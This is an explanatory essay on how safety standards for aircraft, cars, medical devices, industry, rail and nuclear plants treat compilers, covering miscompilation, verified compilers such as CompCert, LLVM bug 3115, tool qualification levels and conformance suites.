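# Certified Compilers in Safety-Critical Software: Risk, Cost and the Measurement of Miscompilation

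## What a miscompilation is and what "certified" can mean

A compiler translates source code, the text that engineers write, into object code, the instructions that a processor runs. Aircraft, cars, reactors and medical devices all depend on object code, and a compiler bug can make that code wrong without warning. Engineers call software safety-critical when its failure can injure or kill people. The industries that build it follow safety standards, which set out the evidence a manufacturer must produce before the product goes into service.

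People disagree about how much of that evidence should concern the compiler. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1052 Complier Clarifications* (2019) responds to makers of unmanned aircraft who feared that they would have to give up free compilers such as GCC and "buy expensive, certified compilers". They do not have to in aviation, because DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, does not require a certified compiler. The Forum suspects that the fear came from other industries, where some standards do push for certified tools. People also add to the confusion by using "certified" for several kinds of assurance, when a compiler can have one kind without the others.

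### From source code to object code

The manual of CompCert, a C compiler intended for life-critical software, describes the stages of compilation. A preprocessor copies in shared files and expands abbreviations. A parser turns the text into a tree that represents its structure. A series of passes then translates the program through intermediate languages, each closer to the machine, into assembly language, a readable form of machine instructions. An assembler converts the assembly language to binary, and a linker joins the pieces and any libraries into one executable file.

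Some passes only translate the program, while others optimise it to make the object code faster or smaller, for instance by computing `2 * 3` once during compilation instead of every time the program runs. Most compilers offer several levels of optimisation. GCC, for example, does little at `-O0` and a great deal at `-O2`. In the blog post *Is That a Compiler Bug?*, John Regehr, a compiler researcher at the University of Utah, writes that he expects more bugs as the optimiser becomes more aggressive.

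A safety-critical project does much of its checking before any of these stages run. Colleagues review the source code against the requirements. Static analysers, which examine a program without running it, look for errors such as division by zero. Some teams go further and prove mathematically that the source code meets its specification. But all of those results concern the source code, and the device runs the object code. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, writes down what such a project tacitly relies on:

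S ⊨ Spec ⟹ C ⊨ Spec

Here S is the source program, C is the compiled code, Spec is any property of the program's behaviour, and ⊨ means "satisfies". A proof about the source code establishes that S ⊨ Spec, but concluding from this that C ⊨ Spec requires a correct compiler. Even if a team has proved that the source code of a braking routine never reads past the end of an array, a compiler bug can produce compiled code that does. Tests run the compiled program, so they exercise the compiler's work as well as the programmer's.

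### When a translation is wrong

A more general definition comes from Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*. Let P be the source program, T the object code and x an input. P(x) is the set of results that the language's rules allow on that input, and T(x) is the set of results that the object code may actually give. The compilation is correct for x when

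T(x) ⊆ P(x)

In words, the source code allows every result the object code may give. P(x) can contain several results because programming languages leave some choices open. C, for example, does not fix the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. If one argument prints "A" and the other prints "B", C allows both "AB" and "BA", and a compiler is correct even if its object code always prints "AB".

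A miscompilation occurs when the compiler accepts a valid program and, without warning, produces object code whose result on at least one input is not one the source program allows. A miscompiled program may therefore give the right answer on every input that anybody has tried. In CompCert's version of the definition, the result includes inputs, outputs and how the program ends, but not execution time or memory use, so a correctly compiled brake controller can still respond too late.

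Many errors inside a compiler never reach the object code. Marcozzi and colleagues call any incorrect internal operation during compilation a compilation fault. A fault may crash the compiler, which is hard to miss. It may also corrupt code that a later pass finds unreachable and deletes, leaving the object code correct. A miscompilation occurs only when a fault makes the object code wrong, so a compiler with known bugs may still compile a given program correctly.

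Undefined behaviour can make a correct compiler appear to be at fault. The C and C++ standards leave close to 200 kinds of operation undefined, including dividing by zero and reading past the end of an array, and when a program performs one of them, the compiled code may do anything. *Is That a Compiler Bug?* gives the example of a function that returns `(x+1) > x`, where `x` is a signed integer. GCC 4.3.2 produced code that does the addition and comparison at `-O1`, but code that always returns 1 at `-O2`. Both are correct because C leaves signed overflow undefined. The answer is 1 for every `x` that does not overflow, and any answer is permitted for the one value that does, so the compiler can omit the computation and always return 1. The `-O2` code looks like a miscompilation because, on the processor in question, adding 1 to the largest integer gives a negative number, which should make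 the comparison false.

For that one value of x, P(x) contains every possible result, so T(x) cannot fall outside it. Leroy gets the same effect by limiting the definition of correctness to source programs that cannot "go wrong". Certifying the compiler therefore does not address this class of error, which engineers have to remove from the source code. Regehr attributes most suspected compiler bugs to undefined and unspecified behaviour.

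### LLVM bug 3115

Another of Regehr's posts, *Safe From Compiler Bugs?*, includes a real miscompilation small enough to follow by hand. The compiler was Clang, the part of the open-source LLVM compiler framework that reads C, and the body of the miscompiled function has three lines:

```c
unsigned int l_19 = 1;
if (1 ^ l_19 && 1) return 0;
return 1;
```

The first line creates the variable `l_19` and sets it to 1. In the second line, `^` is "exclusive or", which gives a 1 in each bit where two numbers differ, and `&&` is logical "and", which gives 1 if both sides are non-zero and 0 otherwise. C groups `^` more tightly than `&&`, so the condition means `(1 ^ l_19) && 1`. The left side is `1 ^ 1`, which is 0, and `0 && 1` is 0, so the condition is false. The program skips `return 0`, and the third line returns 1. The function has no undefined behaviour and takes no input, so the set of allowed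 results is {1}. Regehr (2008), in *clang integer miscompilation*, reported that the compiled program printed 0.

The fault lay in constant folding, the optimisation that works out during compilation any expression whose value is already certain. Eleven days before the report, Lattner (2008), in *[cfe-commits] r59105*, an entry in Clang's public log of changes, had added a legitimate shortcut. `X && 0` is 0 whatever X may be, so the folder can give the answer without knowing X. Lattner's version gave up when the right side did not settle the matter. By the time of Regehr's report the code had a different structure, and it handled `(1 ^ l_19) && 1` like this:

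1. It tried to compute the left side and failed, because `l_19` is a variable.
2. It computed the right side, which is 1 and counts as true, and stored that value in the place meant for the left side's value.
3. It checked whether the stored value decided the result alone. A 0 would have done so, but `X && 1` depends entirely on X.
4. It then carried on into the code for expressions with two known sides, computed the right side a second time, and combined the two values: true and true, which is true.

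Clang therefore compiled the condition as always true and the function as always returning 0, whatever the value of `l_19`. Within a day, Carlsson (2008), in *[cfe-commits] r59938* had separated the two cases, so that the folder again leaves expressions unfolded where it should, and had added the expression to Clang's tests. Regehr's compile command contained no optimisation switch. Safety projects often limit optimisation partly to avoid compiler bugs, but some folding happens anyway.

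### Four things that people call certified

A conformance suite is a fixed collection of programs that tests a compiler against the language standard. Passing it shows that the compiler handled those programs correctly. Such suites do find wrong code. Nullstone's makers reported in 1995 that their suite had found integer division defects in twelve of twenty commercial compilers, a result that the CompCert manual quotes. But a suite contains only the programs somebody thought to include, so it can miss a bug like 3115, which appeared only when an `&&` had an unknown value on its left and a true constant on its right. Ada, a language common in aerospace, has a formal conformity assessment of this kind. *Coverage vs. Correctness*, a page by Rapita Systems, which sells verification services, points out that this assessment does not cover whether the generated code is suitable for safety-related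 use.

A qualified compiler comes with evidence of fitness that an assessor or authority has accepted under a safety standard, for a stated version, configuration and use. Vendors sell the evidence as a qualification kit, or obtain a certificate from an independent assessor. The version matters because patches can introduce bugs. Regehr found that the GCC shipped with Ubuntu 8.04 miscompiled a simple comparison of two small variables at every optimisation level, while the base version of GCC compiled it correctly. Ubuntu's developers had applied about 5 megabytes of patches, one of which introduced the bug.

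Qualification also differs from acceptance. Under DO-178C, a compiler becomes acceptable for one product once that product has met all its verification objectives. The Forum for Aeronautical Software states that this neither qualifies the compiler as a tool nor validates it against a language standard.

In academic writing, "certified compiler" usually means a compiler with a machine-checked mathematical proof that any object code it produces preserves the meaning of the source program. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of formally verified software, has a section on such compilers under that title, but "verified compiler" is the clearer term. The proof applies only when the compiler produces code, so, as Leroy remarks, a compiler that rejected every program would meet the definition and be useless. CompCert's proof does not cover the preprocessor, the assembler or the linker. These belong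 to its trusted computing base, the unproved parts that must be correct for the proof to mean anything.

Translation validation checks that the code a compiler produced from one source program matches that program. The result applies only to that pair, so any change to the source or the compiler settings requires a new check. No validator can decide every case, so a sound one will sometimes reject a correct translation. Regehr's post *Finding Wrong-Code Bugs in the Wild* calls the method the gold standard for finding miscompilations in real software, but acknowledges that there have been few convincing applications to optimised code. The method can also yield a general guarantee. Leroy shows that an unproved compiler and a validator proved correct together amount to a verified compiler, provided the build discards every translation the validator rejects.

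The recent Axon compiler combines several of these. In *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean*, Rinard (2026) describes supervising an AI coding agent, Claude Code, that wrote the compiler and its proofs in 34 days. The proofs cover the plain translation to assembly code but not the optimisation passes. Each pass instead produces a certificate along with its output, and a proved checker discards the output if the certificate fails, so a buggy optimisation can leave the compiled code slower but not incorrect.

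Ordinary testing still found an error that a proof could easily have missed. The compiler was storing values in register x18, which macOS reserves on ARM processors. The proofs relied on a model of the processor, and the processor allows programs to use x18.

### Two views of the risk

One view is that any silent wrong translation is intolerable where lives depend on the software. Marcozzi and colleagues have heard it from some of their own reviewers, for whom every miscompilation bug is a "ticking bomb". Aviation regulators use a figure of about one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition, which is far too low to establish by testing. The most demanding projects therefore rely on analysis and proof of the source code, and a compiler bug can invalidate that evidence. Their compilers may also have few users. An embedded compiler for an unusual chip may have a few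 hundred developers using it, and Regehr thinks the average quality is "not great". Eide and Regehr, in work that the CompCert manual quotes, tested thirteen production-quality C compilers and found that each generated wrong code for some uses of volatile variables, which embedded programs use to communicate with hardware. Careful coding may offer little protection. Regehr's *Safe From Compiler Bugs?* imagines a severely restricted C, with only integers, short functions and simple loops, and argues that most optimisation passes would still have work to do on it. Regehr supports this with six short miscompiled programs, including bug 3115, but did not test it by rewriting large programs.

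The opposing view is that compiler bugs are negligible beside mistakes in requirements and source code, and that a project's own testing catches the ones that matter. Even the CompCert manual agrees for everyday software. Derek Jones's blog post *So you found a bug in my compiler* (2015) goes further and suggests that the GCC and LLVM teams stop responding to researchers who hunt compiler bugs for publication. Neither text makes the claim for aircraft or pacemakers, where the argument has to rest on how projects test. Their tests run the object code, so a compiler's error shows up like any other, and a single test that called Regehr's function and checked the answer would have exposed bug 3115. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes the objectives of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, as all directed at the correctness of the executable code,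 and reports that at that time nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error. Projects at Level A, the grade for software whose failure could be catastrophic, have also used GCC successfully. This record is good evidence that the whole process works, but weaker evidence about compilers, since Rushby also credits the industry's experience, caution and safety culture. The test results also apply only to the object code that the team tested. The Forum for Aeronautical Software warns that a new compiler version or a changed option can invalidate them, and Regehr observes that embedded developers never upgrade the compiler once a big system works, apparently for this reason.

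## What the safety standards ask of a compiler

The main safety standards for aircraft, cars, medical devices, factories, trains and nuclear plants all require manufacturers to address possible errors in their development tools, but none requires a certified compiler for every project. Manufacturers can usually meet this requirement either by producing evidence about the compiler or by showing that later checks would detect a bad translation. The industries differ mainly in how much weight they give those checks, and aviation gives them the most.

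### Aircraft

The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US aviation regulator, recognises the DO-178C guidance as one acceptable way to show that airborne software meets the regulations. A company may propose another way, but if it chooses DO-178C it must follow it in all applicable respects. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European counterpart, matches the American text as far as practicable. DO-178C's objectives apply to four software levels, from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level D, where its effects would be minor.

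DO-178C defines tool qualification as the process of obtaining "certification credit" for a tool on a specific airborne system. Credit means that the tool's result counts as evidence in place of work that people would otherwise do. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates one of the standard's processes and nobody verifies its output. A compiler automates work, but the project's tests run the compiled program and so verify the compiler's output. The Forum names the compiler among the tools that typical aerospace projects use without qualification.

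A team that uses an unqualified compiler still has to plan for the effects of its chosen optimisation level. DO-178C also added the activity of assessing known problems in development tools. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, directs them to check that the developer has identified those problems and has a way to mitigate them. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a commentary on the changes, confirms that the activity covers compilers. A team that uses GCC therefore has to go through GCC's published bugs and decide which could affect its code. Only the team's own verification can catch latent bugs, which are present in the compiler but still unknown to its users.

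Run-time libraries can take more work than the compiler. A compiler for a 32-bit processor may, for example, translate a 64-bit division into a call to a library routine, which the linker adds to the airborne software. The Forum for Aeronautical Software notes that these libraries must meet the same objectives as the rest of that software. At Level A, this means requirements, reviews and full test coverage for code the team did not write, regardless of the compiler's price.

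### When a tool does need qualification

DO-330, the companion document on tool qualification, sets out what a tool's developer and user must do at each of five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. DO-178C decides which level applies. It uses the software level together with three criteria, which LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a briefing from a maker of test tools, describes as follows:

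- Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output is part of the airborne software, so that the tool could insert an error.
- Criterion 2 covers a tool that automates verification and could miss an error, where the project also uses the tool's result to justify cutting other verification or development work.
- Criterion 3 covers a tool that could miss an error within its intended use, with no such further saving.

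| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Criterion 1** | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| **Criterion 2** | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| **Criterion 3** | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The same tool can fall under criterion 2 or criterion 3, depending on what the project claims from it. Suppose a static analyser reports that a program never divides by zero. If the team uses the report only to meet the objective of checking the source code, criterion 3 applies. If the team also uses it to justify dropping some tests, criterion 2 applies. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that DO-178C depends on several overlapping filters to catch errors, and that a claim under criterion 2 removes one of them. The tool therefore has to be more trustworthy. At TQL-4 its developer must document everything the tool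 does and verify the tool against that description. At TQL-5 the project treats the tool as a black box and needs no evidence about its development.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software counts 76 objectives for a tool at TQL-1, the most demanding level, and 14 for one at TQL-5, the least demanding. Its example of a TQL-1 tool is a generator that turns diagrams into Level A source code, which nobody then reviews against the diagrams.

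A compiler would come under criterion 1 if a team wanted to stop verifying its output. For example, if a Level A team proposed to run its detailed tests only on a desktop build and rely on the compiler for the version that flies, the compiler would need TQL-1. That would be very hard to achieve for GCC, because its many contributors never worked to a DO-330 plan. Teams ordinarily avoid the problem by still running the tests on the version that flies.

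According to LDRA, approvals from TÜV, a group of German inspection bodies, and from similar assessors do not count where DO-330 applies, because the authorities assess tool qualification project by project. LDRA has a commercial interest in this claim, since it sells qualification packs for such projects, but its account fits DO-178C's definition, which ties qualification to one airborne system.

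### Object code with no source line behind it

Level A adds one duty that directly concerns the compiler. It arises from structural coverage, the measure of which parts of a program the tests have exercised. Most teams measure coverage on the source code, but a compiler can add instructions that do not appear there.

Suppose a program in a language with run-time checks contains the statement `Pressure(Wheel) := P`, which stores a value in an array with one entry for each of four wheels. The compiler may add code that checks whether `Wheel` lies between 1 and 4 and jumps to an error routine if it does not. A single test with `Wheel` equal to 2 gives complete source-level coverage of the statement but does not take the jump.

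Paragraph 6.4.4.2.b of DO-178C covers code that a compiler adds with no direct trace to the source. Morton's *Object Code Verification and DO-178C Objective A7-9* prints the old and new wording side by side. The current text lets a team analyse coverage on the source code, the object code or the executable. Whichever it picks, if the software is Level A and "a compiler, linker, or other means generates additional code" of this kind, the team should do additional verification "to establish the correctness of such generated code sequences". A note defines this code as code that introduces "branches or side effects that are not immediately apparent" in the source, such as array-bound checks.

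Morton reads this as a duty to show by review, analysis or test that the added code is correct, without necessarily executing it. For the wheel example, a reviewer would confirm that the limits are 1 and 4 and that the comparison uses only the variable `Wheel`. The FAA's guide for its engineers instead refers to "test coverage" of unexpected code. The paragraph's wording supports Morton, since it requires correctness without naming a method.

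DO-178B introduced the duty in 1992 but left it out of its tables of objectives, and some companies resisted it. DO-178C made it objective 9 of Table A-7. The old wording also seemed to imply that Level A teams should measure coverage on object code, which, according to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B*, was never the intention. The FAA still lets companies with established DO-178B processes use them on new projects under certain conditions. LDRA's web page *Source code to object code traceability* prints the DO-178B paragraph as if it were DO-178C's.

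The paragraph covers only code that the compiler adds, so it does not cover every case of wrong code. In LLVM bug 3115, Clang removed a branch, and a reviewer who looked only for extra branches could have approved the result.

For years the usual guide to meeting this duty was CAST-12, a position paper that the Certification Authorities Software Team, an international group of regulators, completed in 2002. It accepted either a manual comparison of the whole program with its assembly listing or a cheaper approach, in which the project team compiles a sample of typical constructs, such as loops and nested conditions, and examines what the compiler adds to each. Morton points out that the findings from a sample hold only for one compiler with one set of options, and only if the compiler always translates a construct in the same way, whatever surrounds it.

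CAST-12 no longer has any official standing. The FAA's *Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST)* page states that the group's papers were neither policy nor guidance, that the group has been inactive since October 2016, and that the agency has removed the links to its past papers. The sampling method survives in DO-248C, the official supporting information for DO-178C. Companies also kept using CAST-12 itself. For example, AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* (2016) applied its approach to one version of the GNAT Pro compiler for one PowerPC processor. CAST-12 is partly out of date, however, because DO-178C extended the duty to linkers and other tools. The linker acts after the compiler has produced the assembly code, so the 2012 commentary concludes that comparing source code with assembly listings is no longer enough.

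Under a related rule in the European space software standard ECSS-E-ST-40C, a supplier of software in the most critical category must also analyse coverage at object-code level if it cannot verify the trace from source to object code.

DO-178C, from 2011, is still the current edition, and no replacement is close. EUROCAE, the European body that publishes the same text as ED-12C, lists the documents under revision on its working group page, *WG-117*. The list contains new editions of the tool qualification document and the supporting information, both targeted for June 2029, but no new ED-12C. A subgroup is also drafting a supplement on off-the-shelf and open-source software. EUROCAE's *WG-117 SG-2* gives target dates of June 2026 for the first version and June 2027 for a revision. That supplement could matter to teams that use open-source run-time libraries in airborne software.

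### Cars

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D, with D the most demanding. The current edition, the second, dates from 2018, and ISO is preparing a third. Clause 11 of Part 8 covers confidence in software tools and applies to every tool that a project relies on for work the standard requires. Each project classifies its tools by how it uses them, so compilers have no fixed class.

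The classification combines two judgements. Tool impact (TI) concerns what a faulty tool could do. A tool gets TI1 if the team can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into the safety-related product nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection (TD) concerns the rest of the process. TD1 stands for a high degree of confidence that the process would prevent the malfunction or detect its wrong output, TD2 for a medium degree, and TD3 for anything less. Together they give the tool confidence level (TCL):

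| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A higher tool confidence level (TCL) means that the project needs more evidence about the tool, not that the tool deserves more confidence, so the name is misleading. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification.

Suppose two suppliers use the same version of a C compiler at `-O2` to build the control software for an electric brake at ASIL D. Both record the version, options, target processor and purpose, then consider how the compiler could fail. A crash is obvious, but a miscompilation can put an error into the brake software. The tool impact is therefore TI2 for both suppliers, regardless of how much they test.

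The supplier with strong testing runs every unit test on the brake's own processor, using the options of the release build. Its engineers take the expected results from the requirements. The tests achieve modified condition/decision coverage, which means they show that each condition in a decision can independently change the outcome. Many coverage tools insert instructions into the program, which can alter what the compiler does, so the team repeats all the tests on a build without those instructions. It also repeats them after any change to the compiler or its options.

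Suppose the compiler wrongly treats one condition as always true, as Clang did in bug 3115. To meet the coverage target, the team must write a test in which that condition is false. In that test the brake software takes the wrong branch, and the result does not match the requirement. The supplier cites such cases to argue for TD1. TI2 and TD1 give TCL1, so the supplier may use the compiler without a certificate, a qualification kit or any further evidence about it.

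The supplier with weak testing runs its unit tests on desktop computers, with a different compiler and processor. On the target hardware, it runs a few dozen braking manoeuvres and measures the brake pressure. Part 6 of the standard allows unit tests away from the target, but the team has to analyse how the two environments differ and specify extra target tests where the differences matter. This team considers integer sizes and adds a handful of tests.

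The same compiler bug could affect this supplier's check for a failed pressure sensor. The desktop compiler would translate the check correctly, so all the unit tests would pass. The object code for the brake would be wrong, but none of the manoeuvres includes a failed sensor, so the error would go undetected. The team therefore has no good argument that its process would catch the error and has to choose TD3, which with TI2 gives TCL3. A supplier that tested on desktops but also ran thorough integration tests on the target might be able to justify TD2 and reach TCL2.

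At TCL2 and TCL3 the standard offers four qualification methods and grades each as recommended (+) or highly recommended (++). The grade depends on the ASIL:

| Method | TCL3: A | B | C | D | TCL2: A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | ++ | ++ | + | + | ++ | ++ | ++ | + |
| Evaluation of the tool's development process | ++ | ++ | + | + | ++ | ++ | ++ | + |
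| Validation of the tool | + | + | ++ | ++ | + | + | + | ++ |
| Development to a safety standard | + | + | ++ | ++ | + | + | + | ++ |

To claim confidence from use, the team needs data from earlier use for the same purpose and in comparable conditions, an unchanged specification, and a systematic record of malfunctions. Evaluating the development process means assessing the vendor's process against a recognised standard. Validation means testing the tool against its requirements, which for a compiler come largely from the language standard. Texas Instruments' *Model-Based Tool Qualification of the TI C/C++ ARM® Compiler* describes a validation that combines the SuperTest conformance suite with the company's own tests. The fourth method, development to a safety standard, is awkward because, according to ISO 26262, no safety standard fully applies to software tools, so developers may select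 the relevant parts.

At ASIL D, the weakly tested brake project would normally choose validation or a compiler whose vendor developed it to a safety standard. Buying a certified commercial compiler is a convenient way to get either, but the project could also validate GCC on its own. If it buys a certified compiler, it still has to confirm that the vendor's assumptions about version, options and use match its own. It could also avoid the need to qualify the compiler by running its unit tests on the target. If the product were an ASIL B window lifter, the same weak testing would still lead to TCL3, but a well-documented record of earlier use would be among the highly recommended qualification methods.

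The weak point in this scheme is TD1. ISO 26262 gives no figure for a "high degree of confidence", and few projects have data on what share of miscompilations their tests would catch. The strongly tested supplier can show that its tests would catch a miscompilation that makes a condition always true, but not one that appears only at one value of a 32-bit input, because its tests may never use that value. The classification therefore relies on an unmeasured estimate to remove every requirement for evidence about the compiler.

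### Medical devices

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, was published in 2006 and amended in 2015, and IEC has been working on a second edition. It divides software into Classes A, B and C, with Class C for software that could contribute to death or serious injury. It has no scheme for qualifying compilers. For Class C, the development plan must name the tools the team will use. For Classes B and C, the team must put tools and settings that could affect the software, such as compiler versions, under configuration control. These rules ensure that the manufacturer knows which compiler it used and can rebuild the software, but they provide no evidence that the compiler was correct.

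Libraries get stricter treatment than compilers, as in aviation. IEC 62304 has a category for software of unknown provenance, meaning software that goes into the device although the manufacturer lacks adequate records of its development. This category excludes the compiler, which stays on the engineers' computers, but can include its run-time library. For Classes B and C, the manufacturer must state what it requires of the library and review the supplier's published list of anomalies for anything that could create a hazard.

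In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the tools through the device manufacturer's quality system. Its rules long required manufacturers to validate software for its intended use if it automated production or the quality system. *General Principles of Software Validation*, from 2002, interpreted this requirement broadly enough to include software that automates device design. Since February 2026 the FDA's regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, which also requires validation, in proportion to the risk.

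Under that guidance, later checks could reduce the testing a tool needed. For example, an automated milling machine might need very little testing if the manufacturer fully verified the machine's output before release. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer that tests the compiled program thoroughly needs less evidence about its compiler. The guidance also advised that teams should normally use the compiler's strictest level of error checking for the final build, or document why they did not.

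In September 2025 the FDA issued *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software*, which replaced the part of the 2002 guidance that contained the milling example. Manufacturers now start from the intended use of a piece of software and consider whether its failure could foreseeably compromise safety. If it could, they should test the software more rigorously. If not, lighter, unscripted testing can be enough. They may also take into account other controls in the process. The guidance covers software used in production and the quality system, not software inside a medical device. A compiler for device software is a borderline case, because it is a tool and not part of the device but belongs more to design than to production. A manufacturer can sensibly apply the guidance's risk-based reasoning to its compiler, but the guidance is not a compiler standard and does not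 require a certificate.

### Industry, rail and nuclear power

The standard that best supports the belief that certified compilers are compulsory is IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry. The Forum for Aeronautical Software gives it as its example when stating that many other standards "do mandate" certified compilers, but then describes it as highly recommending them. The current edition is the second, from 2010, and IEC has been preparing a third.

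IEC 61508 sorts development tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that can end up in the executable. T2 tools, such as coverage analysers, support testing or verification and can miss a defect but cannot create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the executable. For a T3 tool, the developer needs documentation that defines its behaviour, an assessment of how it might fail, and evidence that it conforms to its documentation. That evidence may combine validation with a history of successful use in similar applications. Without this evidence, the developer must control the effects of the tool's faults in some other way, for instance by running two differently built versions of the program and comparing their outputs.

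A table of techniques in IEC 61508 highly recommends "certified tools and certified translators" at safety integrity levels (SILs) 2 to 4, SIL 4 being the highest, and recommends them at SIL 1. The table also highly recommends increased confidence from use, the next entry, at all four levels. The two entries have the same number but different letters, which marks them as alternatives, so a developer needs only one. A SIL 4 project can therefore justify an uncertified compiler with a good record of use. A developer who uses neither technique has to explain why and agree the explanation with the assessor. Many developers understandably buy the certificate, since it is simpler to present to an assessor than years of usage data.

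Buyers may also overestimate what a compiler's certificate covers. Part 7 of IEC 61508, which describes the techniques, cautions that translators are usually certified only against their language or process standards, not for safety. A compiler could earn such a certificate by passing a conformance suite.

In 2023 the European railway standard EN 50716 replaced EN 50128, which covered signalling and control software. The new standard keeps the T1 to T3 classes. A compiler is a T3 tool, for which the standard accepts evidence that the output conforms to its specification or that the process detects failures in the output. The second alternative resembles the argument from testing in DO-178C. A railway supplier may also rely on successful earlier use, validation of the tool, or diverse redundant code that would reveal a fault the tool introduced.

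IEC 60880 (2006), which applies to the most safety-critical computer systems in nuclear plants, covers tools in chapter 14. The effort needed to qualify a tool depends on what an error in it could do and on whether the developer systematically verifies its output. The chapter also regulates the compiler's behaviour more closely than the other standards do. Developers should avoid optimisation, and they must not use it if it makes the object code excessively difficult to understand, test or validate. They must verify or test any optimised code. The compiler must not silently remove programmers' error checks. An ordinary optimising compiler can remove a check when it infers that the check can never fail, as when GCC replaced `(x+1) > x` with the constant 1.

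## What a qualification kit or certificate contains

A project that must produce evidence about its compiler usually buys most of that evidence from the vendor as a qualification kit. Arm supplies a development process report, a release history, a safety manual and a testing report for its safety compiler, along with a certificate and a supporting report from the assessor TÜV SÜD.

When Arm (2014) announced an earlier certificate, it told customers they could use its compiler for work up to SIL 3 or ASIL D "without further qualification activities". The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, states that the user remains responsible for using a tool suitably even when the vendor provides analyses and tests. A buyer could miss this by taking Arm's wording to mean that no work remains.

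### Recording the use case

The user starts by describing the use case: the compiler's version and options, the target processor, the edition of the language and the features the project needs. The options need the most care. Compilers in the GCC and Clang families have around a thousand, according to *Compiler Qualification is Critical for Smart-Device Code* (Electronic Design, 2023) by Marcel Beemster of Solid Sands, which sells compiler tests. Many options only affect error messages, but others change which optimisations run.

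*Automated translation toolchain validation* (2023), by the analysis-tool maker BUGSENG, treats every combination of options as a separate use case. If a team validates a compiler at its default settings and then builds some files at another optimisation level, BUGSENG considers the validation "worth nothing". That overstates the point, since the two configurations share much of the compiler's code and testing one gives some evidence about the other. But nobody can say how much, so a cautious team tests every combination it uses.

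A project may have more combinations than its engineers realise, because build scripts can set options file by file. BUGSENG found 40 use cases in the default build of Xen, an open-source program that lets several operating systems share one computer. BUGSENG and Solid Sands jointly sell a product that detects and tests use cases, so they have an interest in large counts. Beemster does concede that few safety-critical applications are as complex as Xen.

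The kit that Texas Instruments described in 2013 also asks engineers which features they use, and marks each one with a colour:

- Green means that the kit contains tests for the feature's potential errors. Loops in C are an example.
- Yellow means that the project must take a precaution. To guard against optimiser errors, for instance, it can run its own tests twice, with and without optimisation.
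- Red means that the kit offers neither tests nor a precaution, so the project must not use the feature. C++ templates, which generate code for different data types from one pattern, were red.

### Building and running a conformance suite

The tests in a kit come largely from a conformance suite. Its developers go through the language standard and write small programs whose correct results follow from the rules. Each program checks its own results and reports a pass or a failure.

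SuperTest, a suite for C and C++ that Solid Sands now sells, began more than three decades before the Texas Instruments kit. Its test programs follow the order of the C standard, and most focus on one feature so that the cause of a failure is easier to find. The developers also measure which parts of a compiler's source code the suite exercises, and use the gaps to decide which tests to add.

One of its loop tests has two nested loops, and the inner loop changes its counter only through a pointer, a variable that holds the counter's address. An optimiser that did not account for the pointer might treat the counter as constant, in which case the inner loop would never end and the test would fail. After the loops, the program checks that two counters and another pointer have the right values.

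SuperTest also generates tests automatically. IoT Now's *Showcasing the SuperTest compiler’s test & validation suite* (2024), a promotional page, puts the output of SuperTest's stress, optimisation and arithmetic tests at over 13 million lines. Texas Instruments added its own tests for matters the C standard does not cover, such as linking and ARM-specific code generation.

The user runs the suite in the project's configuration. The Texas Instruments kit compiles the selected tests, loads them onto an evaluation board and collects the results. If a test fails, the team must work around the defect, for example by banning the construct that triggers it. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, includes a version of SuperTest in its kit for that compiler too. The tests also exercise parts that CompCert's proof doesn't cover, such as the assembler.

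Ada has the most formal system of this kind. The US Department of Defense used to require "validated" Ada compilers in its programmes. One certificate that the Ada Joint Program Office (1995) awarded to Intermetrics names version 2.0 of the AdaMagic compiler, the Sun workstation it ran on and the Raytheon weapons control computer it produced code for. The certificate expired after about two and a half years. In 1998 the department handed validation to the private sector, and an international standard now sets the rules for it.

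A test suite can contain errors, so the Ada community checks its tests. Brukardt (2006), technical agent of the authority that manages the Ada suite, wrote in a newsgroup message that a committee reviews each test's objective against the standard. Vendors and users can dispute tests, and the authority tracks which rules still have no test. In a few cases the committee changed the standard to match a test because compilers had been passing that test for years.

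### Features that work alone

Passing a suite shows that each tested feature works in small programs, with the chosen options and target. The Ada authorities warn, in procedures quoted by Brukardt, that a certified compiler may still break the standard "under particular circumstances". ISO/IEC (1998), in a draft of the Ada assessment standard, likewise describes certification as a statement that the assessment process found no evidence of non-conformity.

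Real programs combine features, and the output of one optimisation pass becomes the input of the next. No test suite covers every combination of features. For example, a language with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, even ignoring their order and the compiler options in use.

Texas Instruments acknowledges that its kit treats features independently even though they may affect each other. To partly address this, the kit includes a version of the compiler that records which parts of its own source code run. Engineers record one run during the qualification tests and another while compiling their product, then compare them. If the tests already exercised the compiler functions that the product needs, Texas Instruments takes this as a sign that the features are independent enough, or that the tests cover the combinations implicitly.

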